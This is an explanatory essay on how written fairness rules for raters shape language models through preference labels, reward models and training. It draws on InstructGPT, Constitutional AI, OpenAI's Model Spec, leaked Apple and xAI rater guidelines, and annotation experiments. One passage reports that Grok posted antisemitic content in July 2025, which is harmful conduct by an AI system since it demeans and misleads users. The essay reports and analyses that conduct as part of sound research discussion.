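# How rater guidelines on fairness shape the behaviour of trained language models

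## How a written guideline becomes training data

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies first train one on a very large body of general text, which yields a base model, and then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the name, then continued with stray facts about senators and calendar years. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named George W. Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

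In much of post-training, raters, who may be people or AI systems, compare a model's answers and mark the better one, and the company trains the model towards the answers they marked. Raters work from a guideline, a written document that defines a good answer and gives examples. Guidelines often include a rule on fairness. OpenAI's guideline for its InstructGPT models, for example, warned against "using biased language against a particular group". Such a rule passes through several people and calculations before it affects what a user reads, and each step can weaken it or change its meaning.

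### Two colleagues and a late report

Suppose two colleagues, a man and a woman, ask a model which of them is at fault for a late report. He had promised his figures for Tuesday and sent them on Thursday. She had her part ready and did not remind him. Most readers would put most of the blame on him, because he was late. If their roles were swapped, most of the blame should fall on her for the same reason.

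In a swap test, an evaluator asks the same question twice with only the groups or parties exchanged, and compares the answers. If the model blames a man for being late but describes a woman's identical lateness as a failure of communication on both sides, it has judged the same conduct by two standards. This is side-taking, which means favouring one party or position for who or what it is when the facts given do not favour it. One such pair of answers proves little, because a model's wording is partly random. A disposition is a tendency that a trained model shows across many prompts without being instructed to, so finding one requires testing many disputes, with many repetitions.

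Overcompensation is a narrower charge. It means favouring a member of a group over an otherwise identical person because of efforts to prevent that group from being disadvantaged. A swap test cannot establish this cause. The gentler verdict on the late woman might come from the fairness rule or from the novels and advice columns in the base model's training text. Finding out which requires comparing the model with the base model or, better, with a copy trained the same way without the rule.

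A model can also pass the test by blaming both colleagues equally in both versions, even though it gets the facts wrong both times. And when group membership is relevant to the quarrel, swapping the man and the woman changes the case itself, for example if the quarrel is about who covers for a colleague on maternity leave.

### From the guideline to labels

The best-documented early example of this process is InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for their skill at spotting sensitive content. It gave them written instructions and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, so their working guidelines included more than the written document. The instructions also changed during the project. Raters put helpfulness to the user first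 when labelling training data, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

The contractors produced two kinds of data. The first was example answers to about 13,000 prompts, used for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples word by word. A guideline affects this training through whoever writes the examples. If the writer thinks a fair answer to the colleagues avoids naming a culprit, the model learns to write answers that don't name one. Models can now write the examples too. In an account of how it updates the models in ChatGPT, OpenAI describes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

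The other kind of data was comparisons. For about 33,000 prompts, raters ranked four to nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 preference pairs, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Training on these pairs is called preference optimisation. Unlike imitation, it also gives the model examples of what to avoid.

A preference pair records which of two answers a rater preferred, but not how strongly or why. Some early projects asked raters to grade the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers reduced the grades to a binary signal before training the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties. Suppose the model has offered the two colleagues a blunt answer ("the late colleague is at fault") and a soft one ("you could both have communicated better"), and the guideline asks raters to avoid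 answers that show disadvantaged groups in a bad light. One rater, looking at the version where the late colleague is a woman, picks the soft answer because of that guideline. A second rater takes fairness to mean equal treatment and picks the blunt one. A third picks the soft answer because it is more polite, which leaves the same record as the first rater's choice.

In the InstructGPT project, the raters who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor to save money, so most of the disagreement did not appear in the data.

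### From labels to scores

The usual next step is a reward model: a second language model, altered so that it reads a prompt with an answer and puts out a single number. Developers fit it to the preference pairs with a formula that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a rater chooses $y_1$ is

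$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. If raters prefer the soft answer to the blunt one in 73 of 100 similar disputes, the soft answer ends up scoring about one point higher.

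The formula assumes that every answer to a prompt has one fixed value, that accuracy, kindness and fairness all add up to that value, and that only the gap between two answers' values matters. These assumptions rule out circular preferences, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that real preferences are circular when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, a rater could prefer the blunt answer to the soft one for honesty, the soft answer to a lecture on teamwork for brevity, and the lecture to the blunt answer for kindness, and no three fixed values would fit all of those choices.

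The assumption about raters matters more here. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that the formula can be derived by treating each rater's personal bias as an independent random draw, with the same spread for everyone. Errors of that kind average out over many labels, but a guideline is a source of error that raters share. If forty people have read the same sentence about disadvantaged groups and overapply it in the same way, more labels only make the reward model more confident in the mistake. The mixture of raters is also unclear from the result. A 73–27 split could mean that everyone leans slightly towards the soft answer, or that the pool contains two camps with firm and opposite readings of the rule. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot distinguish between these cases.

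The formula compares only answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt changes no prediction. In the swap test, the dispute with the late man and the dispute with the late woman are different prompts, and nothing in the training objective requires the soft answer to lead by the same margin in both. If the labels apply one standard to him and another to her, a reward model can fit both without being penalised. A developer who wants symmetry has to put it into the data or add a separate term for it to the objective.

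### From scores to a trained model

With the reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In symbols, the trained model $\pi$ should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where the second term measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. No rater saw those answers during training. The reward model stood in for the raters, and so for their reading of the guideline, and optimising against it can enlarge whatever tilt it has.

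Many developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the best solution to the objective above has a known form: it is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and then rescaled. Turned round, this gives the score in terms of the model,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

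The last term is very hard to compute, but Bradley-Terry uses only differences between answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply to the preference pairs directly:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right).$$

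Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. The method is simpler than reinforcement learning and did at least as well in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It makes all the same assumptions as the Bradley-Terry model, including the one about shared errors. Although the method trains no separate reward model, an investigator who has the model from before and after training can still compute the score difference between the blunt and the soft answer.

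Companies usually repeat this process. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a loop in which preference data, safety policies and reward models keep changing. A finished model may therefore reflect several versions of a guideline, including some the company has withdrawn.

### When the rater is an AI system

When an AI rater applies a written guideline, human raters no longer have to interpret it. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* paper, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced all human labels for harmlessness with labels from a language model that followed a constitution, a list of around ten written principles. In the supervised stage, a model answered a harmful prompt, then repeatedly criticised its answer using a principle and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the final versions. In the reinforcement learning stage, an AI rater received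 a prompt, two answers and a principle, and picked the better answer in a multiple-choice format. The researchers trained one reward model on these comparisons and human labels for helpfulness.

When an AI model does the rating, its prompt contains the fairness principle word for word. This makes the step from guideline to label far easier to study, because a researcher can change one word, rerun the same comparisons and count the labels that flip. AI labels also cost less: Lambert estimates under a cent each, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference label. His rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. If he is right, an AI rater that misreads a fairness principle will tend to misread it the same way thousands of times, and the Bradley-Terry fit cannot average that error away.

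A rubric is a guideline written as a list of criteria for an AI rater. Developers now write rubrics for single prompts and give each criterion a weight. The total score can serve directly as the training reward, which further shortens the process by skipping preference pairs. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference pairs as the two dominant forms of supervision for tasks where answers cannot be checked automatically.

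Constitutions have also grown beyond short lists. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the document's content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, adds that Claude uses the text to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Both passages are a developer's description of its own method, and neither quantifies how much a given sentence changes the model.

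### The four links

A fairness rule explains how a model treats the two colleagues only if four conditions hold, and each condition needs its own evidence.

1. Wording to labels. Raters who have the rule must choose differently from raters who lack it. Lambert still lists it as an open question whether paid raters follow their instructions or their own values.
2. Labels to scores. The reward model, or the implicit score in the direct method, must pick up the difference. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the raters agreed among themselves, but it is an average over all kinds of prompts, and a reward model could reach it while getting every workplace dispute wrong.
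3. Scores to behaviour. Training must change what the model writes. In general it plainly does: raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the unaided GPT-3 of the same size in about 85% of comparisons.
4. Behaviour in trained cases to behaviour in new ones. A habit that the model learned from disputes between colleagues must appear between, say, a landlord and a tenant. Without this step there is a learned response but no disposition.

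Ouyang and colleagues found that their model hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin when a cannonball hits it at high speed. They suspected that this was partly because they had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", which led raters to favour answers that hedged and the reward model to pick up the pattern. They asked for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the final model.

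The InstructGPT results are mixed on whether trained behaviour extends beyond the cases used in training. The model followed instructions about computer code and in languages other than English, although its training data was more than 96% English. Yet it showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two standard tests of social bias, even though the raters' instructions covered harmful and biased output. This is weak evidence against the effectiveness of fairness rules, since the raters were prioritising helpfulness. A fair test would compare two models whose training differed only in the fairness rule.

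## What fairness and harmlessness guidelines tell raters

Companies word their fairness rules differently, and any test of a rule has to start from its wording. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Outsiders know about the rater guidelines at Apple and at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, mostly from documents that journalists obtained.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

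In May 2024 OpenAI published a first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI meant it partly as a guideline for "researchers and AI trainers" who work on learning from human feedback. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that OpenAI had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from documentation that staff already used.

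One of the draft's default behaviours was "Encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate". Fairness and kindness can conflict. In the dispute over the late report, a rater could cite this heading to support the soft answer as kind or the blunt answer as fair. Two other defaults, "Assume an objective point of view" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind", concerned neutrality. OpenAI illustrated the second with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. It preferred a reply saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs over one calling the claim a misconception.

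By the October 2025 version, fairness had its own rule. OpenAI (2025) told the model to ignore demographic details when it helps people make decisions, "unless legally or contextually required", and to apply the same standards to similar situations. In one example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once as Mike and once as Maria. Giving Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 breaks the rule. The model should still discuss group differences when asked, for instance by giving average SAT scores by ethnicity.

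A separate rule bans hateful content about protected groups, which OpenAI defines by traits such as race, religion, gender and disability. If a user asks for a roommate advertisement that ends "No white people", the model should write the advertisement without that line, but it should include the line if it is "No parents". The rule therefore covers white people as well as minorities, but not every group that someone might want to exclude.

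Both rules have "root" authority, so no developer or user can override them. The neutrality rule is weaker, because a user can switch it off by explicitly asking for one side of an argument. By default, the model should describe the significant views on a contested question and give each space in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI makes an exception for questions with no serious opposing view. For example, if a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should just say yes. The neutrality rule is also slightly asymmetric, because OpenAI asks for cultural context and respect specifically when the model presents "less mainstream" traditions.

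OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the newest version, dated 29 October 2026, as a reorganisation around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Fairness is not among the five. 林 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that objectivity remains a strong default: users can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it.

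In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to its predecessor. He noted that OpenAI had cut its references to kindness, which it classed as style guidance. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. The older example of Mike and Maria has the same weakness. Hardly anyone would defend the 4.5, and a rater who has learned from the example still has to work out what equal standards mean in a quarrel between colleagues.

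### Apple's change of March 2025

Apple uses a contractor, TransPerfect, to rate the answers of its AI models. In September 2025 Politico reported that it had seen two versions of the rating guideline, one in use from 2024 to early 2025 and one that Apple issued in March 2025. According to the summary in 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple had removed sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism". It had also added subjects to a list of sensitive topics, including vaccines, elections, Gaza and policies on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which aim to recruit and support people from under-represented groups. The list already included gun control and LGBTQ+ rights.

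Under the 2024 wording, as quoted by MobileSyrup (2025), intolerance was harmful and included "a reluctance to embrace diversity and equality" as well as discrimination and prejudice. Suppose a user asks whether a firm should keep its diversity targets, and one of two answers argues for dropping them. A rater following the 2024 wording could have marked that answer as harmful for its reluctance about diversity. Under the 2025 wording, discrimination still counts as harmful but DEI is a "controversial" topic, so the rater has reason to consider whether the answer handles a disputed question with care. The same answer could therefore be rejected under the old wording and chosen under the new one.

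An Apple spokesperson responded to the report by saying, "Claims that we've shifted this approach or policy are completely false," and added that the company updates its topics regularly. 9to5Mac noted that Apple did not deny the specific edits. TransPerfect's co-chief executive, Phil Shawe, also called the claims false and said that none of the past year's guideline updates had changed any policy. AppleInsider reviewed the reported changes and judged them routine updates to keep the company's list of concerns current.

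These accounts can be reconciled. Apple's general principles may well have stayed the same while the definitions under them changed, and raters work from the definitions. Politico's comparison is good evidence that the wording changed, but much weaker evidence about motive, and it doesn't show whether raters chose different answers afterwards.

### xAI's instructions to its tutors

xAI calls its raters tutors. In February 2025 reporters described the document that new tutors had to study, drawing also on conversations with seven current and former employees. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* lists ten principles from it, including "be unbiased", "do not moralize, preach, or judge" and "be insightful and minimize equivocation". Most AI companies could sign up to the first of these. Tutors learned what xAI meant by it from sample answers, which the company had rated either as shining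 examples or as violations.

One sample question was whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok answered yes, but added that racism is often systemic and that its effects on white people may differ from its effects on marginalised groups. xAI rated this a violation, objecting that Grok had offered a subjective view without evidence and that the word "however" undermined what should have stayed "a hard yes".

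OpenAI's roommate example also implies a yes to the basic question, since it treats excluding white people as discrimination. The companies seem to differ on what may follow the yes. OpenAI's model answer on SAT scores gives the figures and notes that the gaps reflect factors such as socioeconomic status and access to good schools. A tutor who had just studied the "hard yes" example might well mark the answer down for that note.

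xAI and OpenAI both use versions of a test question about whether misgendering someone is worse than nuclear war, and both say it isn't. xAI accepts an answer that also calls misgendering hurtful. OpenAI wants a plain "Yes" when a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it would be okay to misgender someone to stop a nuclear war.

xAI and OpenAI differ more on balance. xAI faulted an answer about the US border for not giving different viewpoints "equal value", because it listed the government's measures and left out the critics. OpenAI asks for proportionate space, which differs from equal value when one view has far more support. But xAI also told tutors to reject answers that claim both sides have merit "when, in fact, they do not". Tutors therefore have to decide whether both sides have merit before they apply the rule about balance, and their own politics could easily influence that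 decision.

Some of xAI's instructions cover which subjects Grok raises rather than which views it takes. Grok should not bring up racism, Islamophobia or antisemitism unless a user does, and tutors on a later project had to watch for unprompted uses of terms like "LGBTQ+". Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing beliefs heavily, and one of them suspected that it screened out left-leaning tutors. Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, found the job quite normal. The rated samples are stronger evidence than these impressions, but they show only what xAI asked for. Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 are a separate matter. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) links them partly to new instructions given to the chatbot itself.

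### Anthropic's principles

Anthropic's early constitutions were lists of principles for an AI rater. Anthropic said they were meant to help a model "to avoid toxic or discriminatory outputs" and to avoid helping with illegal or unethical activities. The current constitution instead emphasizes character and virtue. Mowshowitz contrasts this with OpenAI's rules of action and thinks the gap between the two companies has widened. An AI rater that applies a description of good character has to work out what a fair-minded person would say to the two colleagues. That may suit unusual cases better than a rule, but it makes it harder to say in advance which answer the rater should choose.

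### Four forms of rule

The companies' rules look less varied when sorted by what a rater has to check. A symmetric rule requires the same treatment for everyone, as in the example of Mike and Maria. A group-specific rule protects named groups, or people with listed traits, from certain kinds of content. OpenAI's ban on hateful content is of this type, though it also covers majorities. An outcome-based rule sets a target of equal results across groups. None of the OpenAI and xAI rules described above sets such a target, and Apple's old phrase about embracing equality only hints at one. A procedural rule governs how an answer reaches its conclusion rather than what it concludes, usually by requiring the answer to present both sides.

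The table shows whether a rater would probably choose the blunt or the soft answer to the two colleagues under each form. The entry for the outcome-based rule is based on the assumption that the model blames women more often than men across comparable disputes.

| Form of rule | The late colleague is a man | The late colleague is a woman | What the rater has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Blunt | Blunt | Which answer would be right with the roles swapped |
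| Group-specific | Blunt | Soft, if blame counts as demeaning | Whom the rule protects, and from what |
| Outcome-based | Blunt | Soft | How the model treats both groups across many disputes |
| Procedural | Soft | Soft | Whether the quarrel has two defensible sides |

A symmetric rule would also allow the soft answer in both versions. The facts favour the blunt answer, and the rule only prevents the rater from abandoning it when the colleague who was late is a woman. Raters normally see one version of the dispute, so they have to imagine the other to follow the rule. A developer could make this easier by showing them both.

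The group-specific row depends on how raters interpret the rule. Saying that a woman sent her figures late doesn't demean women, and a careful rater under OpenAI's ban would choose the blunt answer in both versions. A cautious rater might still avoid it in case a reviewer disagrees. That rater wouldn't have the same worry when the late colleague is a man, so the labels would be uneven even though nobody wrote an uneven rule for workplace disputes.

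Outcome-based rules are hard for raters to apply. Whether the late woman should get the soft answer depends on how often the model blames women and men overall, which a rater can't see from a single comparison. If the model blamed men more often, the rule would favour the soft answer for the man instead. A developer would have to measure the totals and turn them into an instruction raters can use, such as "in close cases, avoid blaming the woman", which can stay in the guideline long after the totals have changed.

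A rater following a procedural rule would choose the soft answer in both versions of a swap test, so the test would miss the error. OpenAI's exception for one-sided questions and xAI's warning about false balance both address this problem. Under either, a rater who thinks the facts are clear should choose the blunt answer in both versions.

### Two views of fairness

An old disagreement underlies these forms, and the Model Spec includes it as a sample question about affirmative action. OpenAI accepts a reply explaining that supporters want equal opportunities for groups held back by past inequality, while critics consider favouring people by group to be itself discrimination. It also accepts a reply in which the model declines to give an opinion.

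Critics hold that fairness means treating individuals equally. Their best argument is that leniency towards one person can be unfair to another. If the woman who sent her figures late is judged more gently because women have often been blamed unjustly, some of the blame moves to a man who sent his on time and had no part in those injustices. Group membership is a crude guide to disadvantage, because a preference for a group helps its most comfortable members and passes over people outside it who have had harder lives. Equal treatment is also easy to check. People who disagree about history can run the same swap test and agree on the result, which matters for a product that serves all of them.

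Supporters hold that fairness includes a remedy for group disadvantage. Their best argument is that records are often poor measures of what they stand for. Suppose two applicants are equally able, but worse schools have lowered one's entrance test score by five points. With a pass mark of 70, one scores 72 and gets in, while the other scores 67 and doesn't. Applying the same pass mark to both therefore treats equally able people differently. Ignoring group membership in such a case preserves the effect of the schools, and a model can do this across a very large number of decisions. A defender of equal treatment can answer that it is better to ask about each applicant's school. Supporters can reply that a decision-maker often doesn't have that information, and that a group average is better than nothing.

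These positions overlap more than the political argument suggests. If a base model has learned from its training text to judge women more harshly, retraining it to judge both sexes alike satisfies equal treatment, and most supporters of remedy would welcome it too. The two sides disagree about whether to go further and offset disadvantages that arose outside the model. Supporters of remedy can also accept the scores for Mike and Maria, since the user wants the proof graded and a name adds nothing to it. Their argument is strongest when someone uses an imperfect measure to allocate a scarce good. It seems much weaker when someone asks who was late, because past disadvantage doesn't change the day the figures arrived.

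The wording of a symmetric rule doesn't settle the disagreement either. OpenAI tells its model to consider "relevant context", but the two sides disagree about whether an applicant's group is relevant.

Overcompensation is therefore an error on one view but can be the intended result on the other. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another reach the pass mark of 70, and a developer lowers the second group's mark to 65 so that 60% of its members pass too. An applicant who scores 67 now passes in the second group but fails in the first. Evaluators from both camps would measure the same gap in a swap test, but the supporter of remedy would report that the rule worked, while the other evaluator would report a fault. The supporter of remedy could still find a fault if 80% of the second group passed, or if the model started adding points to Maria's proof.

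Governments can also choose between these views. In July 2025 President Trump barred federal agencies from contracting with companies whose chatbots show partisan bias, and the order counts DEI as a form of it (Michigan Public, 2025). He described the aim as "truth, fairness and strict impartiality". A company that sells to those agencies now takes a commercial risk if it adopts a rule that aims at equal results. The order came four months after Apple's March guideline, so it cannot explain those edits, although the administration was already attacking corporate diversity programmes.

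### How much is public, and how often it changes

OpenAI is unusually open about its intentions: it has released the Model Spec into the public domain and published at least five versions since May 2024. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) announced a major update with more emphasis on intellectual freedom. In December 2025, *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (OpenAI, 2025) added principles for users under 18.

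The Model Spec is not the full set of instructions that raters receive. OpenAI explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it writes the document mainly for human readers and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. It usually aims to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a model that breaks a published rule may not have been trained to follow it yet. OpenAI also admits that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the text, which it treats as a serious bug. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies like OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarising subjects.

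Guidelines for raters can change much faster than public documents. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) describes an Apple document of about 170 pages called "Preference Ranking Guidelines". Apple released version 3.1 on 23 September 2024 and version 3.2 seven weeks later. Smaller changes come more often. Shawe, in his denial, said TransPerfect had received more than 70 updates over the past year, more than one a week. Anyone who wants to connect a batch of labels with a sentence in a guideline needs to know which version the raters were using.

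## How instructions change human labels and the classifiers trained on them

A guideline affects a model only if raters label differently because of it. Survey research gives some reason to expect that they will. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, note that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. Such changes in wording affect opinions more than reports of fact, and judgements of fairness are closer to opinions.

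Several research teams have given random groups of raters different instructions for the same items, compared the labels, and sometimes trained a small model on each set of labels. Most of these experiments concern hate speech, forum rules or reading-comprehension questions, so applying their results to the case of the two colleagues and the late report takes some inference.

### Short rules and detailed ones

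Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly split 60 raters into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" A second group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using a detailed guideline that set them out. A control group answered the same question as the second group, but with only a short definition.

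Raters who gave their personal opinion agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, and those with the detailed guideline 93.7% of the time. These percentages look better than they are, because people who label at random also agree fairly often. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce, given how often the raters use each label. A kappa of 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The opinion group scored 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 67%. The group with the detailed guideline scored 0.78.

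The control group, whose members were told to apply criteria, scored only 0.15. They agreed no better than people who gave their own opinion, and they disagreed about much the same posts. The short definition they were given seems to have left them relying on their own views. OpenAI gave its InstructGPT raters a similarly short warning about "biased language against a particular group". If the result carries over, it is hard to predict from such a clause how raters will apply it, and the accompanying examples and answers to questions may matter more.

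High agreement among raters doesn't make their labels correct. A detailed guideline replaces their various opinions with the company's, so they all repeat any mistake in it. Röttger and colleagues accept this drawback when a company needs to apply one policy throughout, but recommend inviting raters' opinions when the aim is to learn what different people believe. They think the worst option is to make no deliberate choice between the two approaches, as they say most dataset creators had done.

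The experiment can't show which part of the detailed guideline produced the agreement. Ordinary labelling projects can't either because, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out, raters don't record which clause they relied on. The paper cites one known exception, a project on antisemitism in which raters had to name the guideline that applied to each item.

In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) showed paid raters 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each with its correct answer, and asked them to mark the important words. Four versions of the instruction were near-paraphrases. For example, one asked for words that "support" the answer, and another for words "critical for predicting" it. With the second wording, raters marked fewer words in the reviews (29% instead of 36%) but more in the questions (43% instead of 32%). Chiang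 and Lee found no meaningful pattern in these differences, and with three raters per text, some of them are probably noise.

A fifth version told raters to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. The share of marked words fell to 21% in the reviews and 20% in the questions, the lowest of any version. On the reviews, raters also agreed with one another most under this instruction. By analogy, replacing "unfair" with "biased" in a guideline may have no predictable effect. Telling raters to check whether they would pick the same answer with the man and the woman swapped would probably change more labels, because it gives them a definite test to apply.

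### Asking about a feature or about a violation

Guideline writers can ask raters whether an answer has some feature or whether it breaks a rule against that feature. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people answer these two questions differently, even though they look equivalent. They wrote four mock codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule on dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had 20 people label every item under each type of question.

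In the descriptive condition, raters said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted an item as a violation if the rater reported any of them. In the normative condition, raters read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and ticked the features that justified their judgment.

Descriptive raters, who only reported features, produced more violations than raters in the other condition under all four codes. The difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two conditions gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. Among meals on which the descriptive raters disagreed with each other, the share was 63%.

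Balagopalan and colleagues checked several simpler explanations for why asking raters for a verdict instead of a description changed many labels. Raters who saw the rule might just have known more about the situation, so the researchers told another group the purpose, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. The gap remained. They also asked whether items complied with the rule instead of whether they violated it, and moved the verdict before or after the list of features. Neither change made a significant difference in the subsamples they tested. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone, but they didn't test this.

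The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the verdicts of people who had read the rule. The classifiers trained on feature reports were less accurate and raised more false alarms. Training on feature reports instead of verdicts reduced accuracy about as much as randomly corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, switching the small text model from feature reports to verdicts raised accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature reports and using a larger model raised it by 2.1%.

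Accuracy here means agreement with the verdicts, which the test treats as correct. Someone who wanted strict enforcement could say that the labels from the feature reports followed the rule properly and the people giving verdicts were too lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues call it an open question which procedure is right. Whichever is right, training on the stricter labels produced a stricter model.

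A fairness guideline involves the same choice. Suppose a developer asks raters, "Does this answer portray a woman negatively?" The blunt answer about the woman who sent her figures late arguably does, since it says she was at fault. If the developer asked instead whether the answer is unfair to her, most raters would presumably say no. A developer who treats every yes to the first question as a reason to reject the answer will collect data that favours the soft answer, even if few raters thought the blunt one unfair.

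### Examples and stray words

Guidelines usually contain examples, and people imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading instructions. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the instructions' examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and 60.5% of the questions the workers wrote. In Quoref, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a passage refers to, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the collected questions began with "What is the name" or a close variant.

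The match could partly reflect the tasks themselves, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues had ten participants write questions with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the Quoref task, the share of questions asking for a name fell from 32% with examples to 8% without. The sample is small, but the results suggest that the examples caused much of the repetition and the task caused some of it.

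A single word in a guideline can spread into the data. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied conversations about films in which employees played a digital assistant. The employees' guideline was 324 words long, 20 of them forms of "like", and more than half of its sentences contained one. The employees used the word in their opening turn in 72% of conversations, and when they did, users used it in their first reply 58% of the time. In a separate test, Hansen and Søgaard asked people a question about films that used "like", "love" or "prefer", and collected 40 replies for each verb. People tended to repeat the verb they had read.

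Hansen and Søgaard also trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, to recognise when a sentence in these conversations stated a preference. It scored 79.1 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Replacing "like" in the test sentences with "am out of this world passionate about" lowered the score to 73.8. On film discussions from Reddit, the model scored 65.9. Varying the verb in the training data to reduce the overuse of "like" raised the Reddit score by only 1.6 points, so most of that drop probably came from other differences in how people write on Reddit.

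People wrote text in these studies, whereas most raters choose between answers. The task in Chiang and Lee's experiment, marking words in reviews, is closer to choosing. They kept one loose instruction the same and added four worked examples, which marked either single words or whole phrases. Raters who saw the phrase examples marked 45% of the words, against 36% for those who saw the single-word examples. Neither set of examples made raters agree more with one another, whereas the precise test both changed the average label and increased agreement, at least for the reviews.

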